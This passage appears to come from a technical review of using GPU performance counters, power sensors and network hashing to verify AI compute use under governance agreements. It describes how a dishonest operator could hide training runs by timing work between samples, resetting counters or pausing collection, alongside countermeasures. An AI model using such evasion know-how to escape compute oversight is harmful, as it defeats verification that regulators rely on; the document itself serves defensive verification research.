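5. A central server adds up histograms from many users without decrypting them. Only the chip designer can decrypt the total.

Different machines measure different kernels because their starting points differ. With independent random starting points, the chance that at least one of u runs measures a particular kernel is

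1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ᵘ.

The chance of measuring a given kernel at least once is 63% for 10,000 runs and 99.995% for 100,000. Picking new starting points matters even on one machine. If a training step launches exactly 1,000 kernels, every 10,000th kernel is the same one in the step, so Penrose would measure only that kernel until it picked a new starting point.

In Penrose, the machines collect one or two counters at a time and switch to others later. In a simulation of 100,000 GPUs running 2,000 programs, this schedule covered more than 99% of the kernels for one counter within 8 to 24 hours. For ten counters, a chip designer could wait ten days for the same coverage, or switch more often and cover about 85% of the combinations of programs and counters each day. The simulation used copies of 154 real programs and assumed that each GPU was active 10% of the time. Programs that few people run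 would take much longer to cover.

McDougall and colleagues measured the slowdown by running the 154 machine learning programs on an A100 with Nsight Compute. Measuring one kernel in 1,000 slowed the programs by 7.55% on average. Measuring one in 10,000 slowed them by 0.045% on average, although some short programs slowed by up to 7%. If each measurement took the same time, the average slowdown at the lower rate would be about 0.76%. The measured figure may be lower because some runs launched too few kernels for Penrose to measure many of them.

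The load on the network and server is also low. The average kernel lasted 30 microseconds, so a busy GPU takes about 50 minutes to collect the 10,000 measurements in each histogram. With 100,000 GPUs, the server would receive about 33 histograms a second, and McDougall and colleagues' test server could add up more than 8,000 a second. They estimate that the server costs 6 cents per GPU per year.

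To provide a baseline for checking accuracy, memory bandwidth was first recorded for every kernel in each program. Each program was then run on 32 A100s with sampling, and the histograms were compared. The average error was 1.12% per bin. Only 1.4% of the bins had errors above 5%, and together these bins represented 0.064% of the running time.

Histograms can reveal patterns that an average hides. McDougall and colleagues recorded a run of Llama 3 405B, a large language model, and converted the readings to the format Penrose would send. The histogram had two separate groups of readings. Tensor activity was about 60% and memory activity 22% while the model processed the user's text, compared with about 6% and 49% while it generated its answer. Average tensor activity was 14.7%, which on its own suggests a lightly used GPU.

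Penrose has to record tensor activity and memory activity in one two-dimensional histogram to show how often high tensor activity coincides with low memory activity. A designer who had two separate histograms and assumed that the metrics were independent would expect this combination in 1.9% of the readings, but the true share was 15.2%.

The histogram doesn't preserve the order of events. In this run, the model processed text in three periods of 3.7, 0.2 and 0.2 seconds, but a single period of 4.1 seconds would have produced the same histogram. Penrose discards the timing because it could help someone identify the user. For the same reason, the chip designer can't use the data to work out how much computing a particular GPU or customer did.

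## Work timed to fall between samples

Proposals for verifying how companies and countries use AI hardware need the information about individual customers that Penrose discards. Rules on large training runs usually set a compute threshold, such as the 10²⁵ floating-point operations in the EU's AI Act, and someone has to check that operators report their runs honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the rules in the EU, the US and the UK and found that none had an independent technical way to verify the figures companies report.

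### Proposals to use counters as evidence

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early method that does not use performance counters. A chip's firmware would save parts of the neural network in its memory at random times, and inspectors would later compare the saved parts from a random sample of chips with the owner's training records.

More recent proposals would measure how much work the chips do. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes compute accounting, which would need an on-chip meter for clock cycles or some other measure of activity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes that each data center keep a register of what its chips do. After the verifier checked the entries, the data center would have to show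 that too few unverified chip-hours remained for a forbidden training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the chips' security hardware certify each workload, with separate checks for undeclared work because an operator could hide or delete certificates.

Ansari says that adapting GPUs' existing counters is the cheapest way to build such a meter, but also the weakest against a dishonest operator, because chipmakers designed these counters for debugging. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counts. Someone with that control would not need to time work to fall between samples.

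Timing work to fall between samples matters when the readings can be trusted. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, consider two kinds of cheater. A cloud tenant controls only its own programs, so the cloud provider can trust the readings it collects. An owner controls all the software on the machine, so the verifier needs tamper-resistant readings, signed data and protected monitoring software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, point out that tamper-resistant readings and verified monitoring firmware don't exist yet.

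Shavit assumes that the operator will break the rules only if it can still appear to comply. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, makes the same assumption even about a government that cooperates with all its country's companies. An operator that wants to appear compliant can't unplug the monitor, because the missing data would raise suspicion.

### What a short burst leaves in the record

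Suppose a GPU runs at a constant clock speed, uses its tensor cores fully for 3 seconds of every 30, and is otherwise idle. The verifier stores one value every 30 seconds.

| Stored value | Tensor activity in the record |
|---|---|
| Average from an accumulating counter over the full 30 seconds | 10%, wherever the burst falls |
| Average over the last second only | 0% unless the burst overlaps that second |
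| State at one instant | "Idle" unless the burst overlaps that instant |
| Blank, because someone has paused collection | Unknown |

In the first case, the verifier doesn't know when the burst happened, but the record includes all of it. The operator can still hide work because the verifier is uncertain what the declared work should have produced. In the 608 training jobs that Pedersen and colleagues examined, utilization calculated from DCGM differed from the jobs' own figures by an average of 6.2 percentage points. A verifier who tolerated that much disagreement on 10,000 GPUs could miss as much work as 620 GPUs do at full speed. Careful timing wouldn't change this margin.

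Point samples are much easier to avoid if the operator knows when they will happen, but some signals still reflect recent activity. A GPU takes time to cool, and a paused job may leave its data in memory. Rahman and Tajdari read nine signals once a second, including utilization, power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier analyzed windows of up to 30 seconds and distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of GPU.

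They then tested attackers who knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked, including its fixed time windows. These attacks evaded that version up to 94% of the time. After being retrained on other attacks of this kind, the classifier detected 43–87% of the new ones. Predictable measurement therefore helped the attackers even though the classifier used several signals.

Multiplexing leaves much shorter gaps in observation, so with turns of 100 milliseconds the tensor counter would still record part of a 3-second burst. To avoid being recorded, the work would have to stop and start in step with the turns, a deliberate form of aliasing. A verifier shouldn't rely on DCGM's schedule being unpublished, because anyone with the same type of GPU can study it.

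Whether scheduling can hide work from DCGM depends on how much of each period the stored values cover. On an H100 with an unbroken series of interval averages, scheduling alone hides only the work's timing within each interval. If the database keeps only a one-second average out of every 30 seconds, work can be hidden in the other 29. A paused collector measures nothing, but NVIDIA's software returns blank values during a pause, so the verifier can see the gap.

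### Checks at random times

A verifier who can only take point samples can choose their times at random. If hidden work runs for a fraction a of the time, one random check misses it with probability 1 − a. The probability that k independent checks all miss it is (1 − a)ᵏ, so

probability of detection = 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ.

With a = 5% and k = 100, this is 99.4%.

| Share of time with hidden work | 10 checks | 100 checks | 1,000 checks | Checks needed for 99% |
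|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 4,603 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% | 459 |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Almost 100% | 90 |
| 20% | 89% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 21 |

The operator must not be able to predict the checks. One check at a random minute of every hour is too predictable, because after each check the operator knows that no other will come that hour. In Shavit's design, the chip has a small probability of saving a snapshot on every clock cycle, so the operator can't use the time of the last snapshot to predict the next. The checks also have to be far enough apart to be independent. A hundred checks within one second provide little more information than a single check.

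The formula also assumes that the operator can't stop the work after noticing a check. If the operator notices 90% of checks in time, work that runs 5% of the time is visible to only 0.5% of them, and 100 checks have a 39% chance of detecting it. Checks that require a profiler are especially easy to notice. For example, *Wave* (Xu et al., 2026) uses counters from Nsight Compute to test whether a language model is as large as its provider says. According to Rahman and Tajdari, this adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time.

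Each check must also detect hidden work without too many false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had a false-positive rate of 3.06%. If errors were independent, 100 checks of an honest operator would have a 96% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The verifier therefore needs a second test before accusing anyone. Cankaya recommends that both sides agree in advance on how to investigate an anomaly, so that they can tell ordinary faults from real violations.

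Shavit applies the same calculation to chips as well as times. Let q be the share of the owner's chips that took part in a forbidden run, r the average number of snapshots per chip per day, m the number of days and s the number of chips inspected. Then

probability of detection = 1 − [1 − q(1 − e⁻ʳᵐ)]ˢ.

The term in round brackets is the probability that a participating chip saved at least one snapshot. If a chip saves one snapshot every ten days on average, this probability is 95% after 30 days.

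Shavit's example is a training run as large as the one that produced Chinchilla, a 2022 language model. Spread over a year, it would occupy about 19 H100s at full speed. A 90% chance of detecting it would take 132 inspections a year if the owner had 1,000 chips, and about 13,300 if the owner had 100,000. Larger runs are easier to detect because they use more chips. For a run of about 10²⁵ operations, 771 inspections would be enough for the owner with 100,000 chips.

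Monfared and colleagues suggest a random check that doesn't depend on the GPU's counters. The verifier sends the GPU a new puzzle, such as a series of matrix multiplications with random inputs, and measures how long the answer takes. If other work is using the tensor cores, the answer should arrive late. Other puzzles require a lot of the GPU's memory, so a hidden job that kept its data there would interfere with them. But the puzzles use power and computing time, and the operator necessarily knows when one arrives. Monfared and colleagues present the results as indications of use rather than proof.

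### Checking that a kernel ran as expected

A verifier may also want to know whether the GPU ran the right program. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses counters to detect when an attacker has changed a kernel's behavior. The paper assumes that the counters are trustworthy and the attacker is an outsider, so its results don't show how well the method would work against a dishonest operator.

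ShadowScope first records how the counters change during trusted runs. It inserts a tiny marker kernel before and after each kernel it checks. The markers perform an unusual memory operation that shows up in one of the counters, so the recordings can be lined up. During a later run, a CPU thread repeatedly reads four counters through CUPTI and compares the results with the trusted recording. A segment matches if its correlation with the recording exceeds 0.8, and four mismatches in a row trigger an alarm. Checking each kernel separately prevents a small delay in one from spoiling the comparison for the rest of the program.

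The team tested four attacks on a V100 and a consumer GPU, the RTX 4060, running each program 100 times normally and 100 times under attack.

| Attack | GPU | Average detection rate | Average false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirecting a kernel to the attacker's code | V100 | 96% | 9% |
| Skipping parts of a neural network | V100 | 95% | 2% |
| Corrupting memory through repeated access (Rowhammer) | RTX 4060 | 100% | 4% |
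| Slowing down memory | RTX 4060 | 100% | 4% |

Short kernels caused the most false alarms. In a sorting program, some kernels gave fewer than 20 readings each, and 25% of normal runs looked like attacks. Other programs on the GPU also disturbed the readings. When a simple vector-addition program ran alongside a neural network, the average similarity between the network's readings and its normal recordings fell from 0.98 to 0.90.

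Almusaddar and colleagues blame NVIDIA's monitoring hardware, which samples too slowly for short kernels, can't collect some counters together, and can't reliably separate kernels that run at the same time. Collecting the data also slows programs down, though they don't say by how much. The low sampling rate may be partly due to the older CUPTI interface they used, since PM sampling on newer GPUs can take a reading every microsecond.

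ShadowScope+ is a proposed hardware change that would give each SM eight counters and a small buffer. Each SM would send its counts to a checking unit on the chip, which would add up the counts from all active SMs, compare them with the trusted recording, and stop the kernel if they differed too much. In simulations, ShadowScope+ slowed programs by 4.6% on average, from 0.4% for a sorting program to 9.2% for a small neural network, and increased the chip's area by about 0.03%. The simulated GPU was based on a much older design with only 15 SMs, so these figures may not apply to a modern data center GPU.

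### Keeping a complete record

A verifier does not need random checks to measure total work if a trustworthy counter runs all the time. DCGM's cumulative counters for elapsed and tensor-active cycles are a good starting point, because a missed reading loses detail but not the total. A reset is more serious. Suppose a counter stands at 500 at one reading, rises to 800, resets to zero, and reaches 600 by the next reading. The verifier would calculate an increase of 100 when the true increase was 900. The elapsed-cycle counter can help reveal the reset, since it should rise at a rate consistent with the clock speed and the time between readings.

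Collecting a fixed set of metrics without multiplexing avoids the gaps that occur when metrics take turns being measured. However, the set also has to cover arithmetic outside the tensor cores, and a T4 can't collect all of those metrics at the same time as tensor activity. On any GPU, the verifier should control the list of metrics and log every change to it.

Some gaps are unavoidable, for example when an engineer needs the counters for Nsight Compute. Compute accounting can handle these gaps by assuming that the GPU worked at full speed during them. If engineers paused collection for ten minutes a day on every server in a cluster of 10,000 H100s, the gaps would total about 25,000 GPU-days a year. In Shavit's calculations, training GPT-3 takes 3,640 H100-days at full speed, so the gaps could in principle hide several such runs. Large training runs need many GPUs at once, though, so pausing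 the servers at different times would make the gaps much less useful for hiding one.

### Comparing the counters with energy use

Measuring energy provides a check on the counters, because all computing uses energy. An electricity meter records cumulative use, so its total includes work timed to fall between readings. Converting that total into a number of operations is difficult because the energy per operation varies. On an A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules per operation, depending mostly on the number format.

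They calculated how much hidden work an energy total leaves room for. Let h be the share of the GPU's capacity that the declared work uses. Each declared operation costs between e₁ and e₂, each hidden operation costs at least e₃, and u is the uncertainty in the GPU's idle power divided by its peak operations per second. As a share of the GPU's capacity,

hidden work ≤ [h × (e₂ − e₁) + u] / e₃.

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. For declared work in FP16, e₁ was 1.10 picojoules, e₂ was 2.19 and u was 0.13. Hidden work in an 8-bit integer format cost as little as 0.51. With h at 42%, the formula gives

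(0.42 × 1.09 + 0.13) / 0.51 ≈ 1.16.

The energy total therefore can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the GPU's FP16 capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the GPU performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as FP16 ones, so it could do that much work in the remaining 58% of the time. This is an upper limit, and the worst cases might not all occur together on real hardware. Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule with matching energy use that hid at least 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% when the operator was most restricted and the verifier had the most information.

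Energy is more useful for exposing false counter readings. The A100 drew 63–96 watts without any declared work. If its counters reported no activity while an outside meter showed 300 watts, the verifier would have good reason to investigate.

A power sensor that measures only part of each period also leaves time unobserved, so its readings need the same scrutiny as the counters. Suppose a sensor measures for 25 milliseconds of every 100, and a GPU draws 400 watts for 25 milliseconds and 100 watts for the other 75. The true average is 175 watts, but the sensor could report anything from 100 to 400, depending on when the work starts. A verifier can test for this by repeating a short load at different starting times and comparing the reported averages. Accuracy specifications may not be enough to rule out the problem. Kimpson and colleagues found none for the A100's built-in energy counter and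 assumed a 5% error, based on NVIDIA's figure for power readings on much older GPUs.

A sensor outside the GPU removes the need to rely on the built-in one. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power cable of an H200 and took about 200,000 readings a second. A program learned the pattern of the current during declared work (running a language model and idling), then raised an alarm when the current departed from that pattern for several seconds.

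Kimpson directly tested whether a monitor could detect work hidden in short bursts, by alternating training with declared work in episodes of 5.1 to 240 seconds. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that the recording covered in full, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. By comparison, one point sample every 30 seconds would miss a 5.1-second episode 83% of the time, even if the episode started at random.

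The monitor depends on a recording of only the declared work. If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier makes that recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training. Kimpson therefore recommends supervising the recording and regularly testing the monitor with known training. An alarm means only that the GPU is doing something undeclared, which may not be training. The experiment used one GPU and a small model, and the hidden work didn't adapt to the monitor.

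### Comparing the counters with network traffic

Results of hidden work usually have to leave the data center to be useful. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting a device on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world to calculate a hash, a short fingerprint, of everything that passes. The operator keeps the data, and the verifier keeps the hashes. The verifier can later select some of the traffic and ask the operator to submit the original data to a secure facility, which checks that the data matches the hashes and follows the rules.

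Because the devices record all the traffic, sending results at a particular moment doesn't help the operator hide them. The operator might instead try to encode information in the timing or unused parts of messages, so the proposal includes a gateway that removes such hidden signals.

Cankaya also relies mainly on network recordings, and considers total operation counts insufficient for an agreement between rival countries. Two jobs with the same tensor activity can use different models for different purposes, one allowed and the other forbidden. In Cankaya's system, the verifier would pick random pieces of recorded traffic and rerun the declared model on the same inputs to see whether the outputs match. Counters could also show whether the GPUs did much more work than the recorded traffic can explain.
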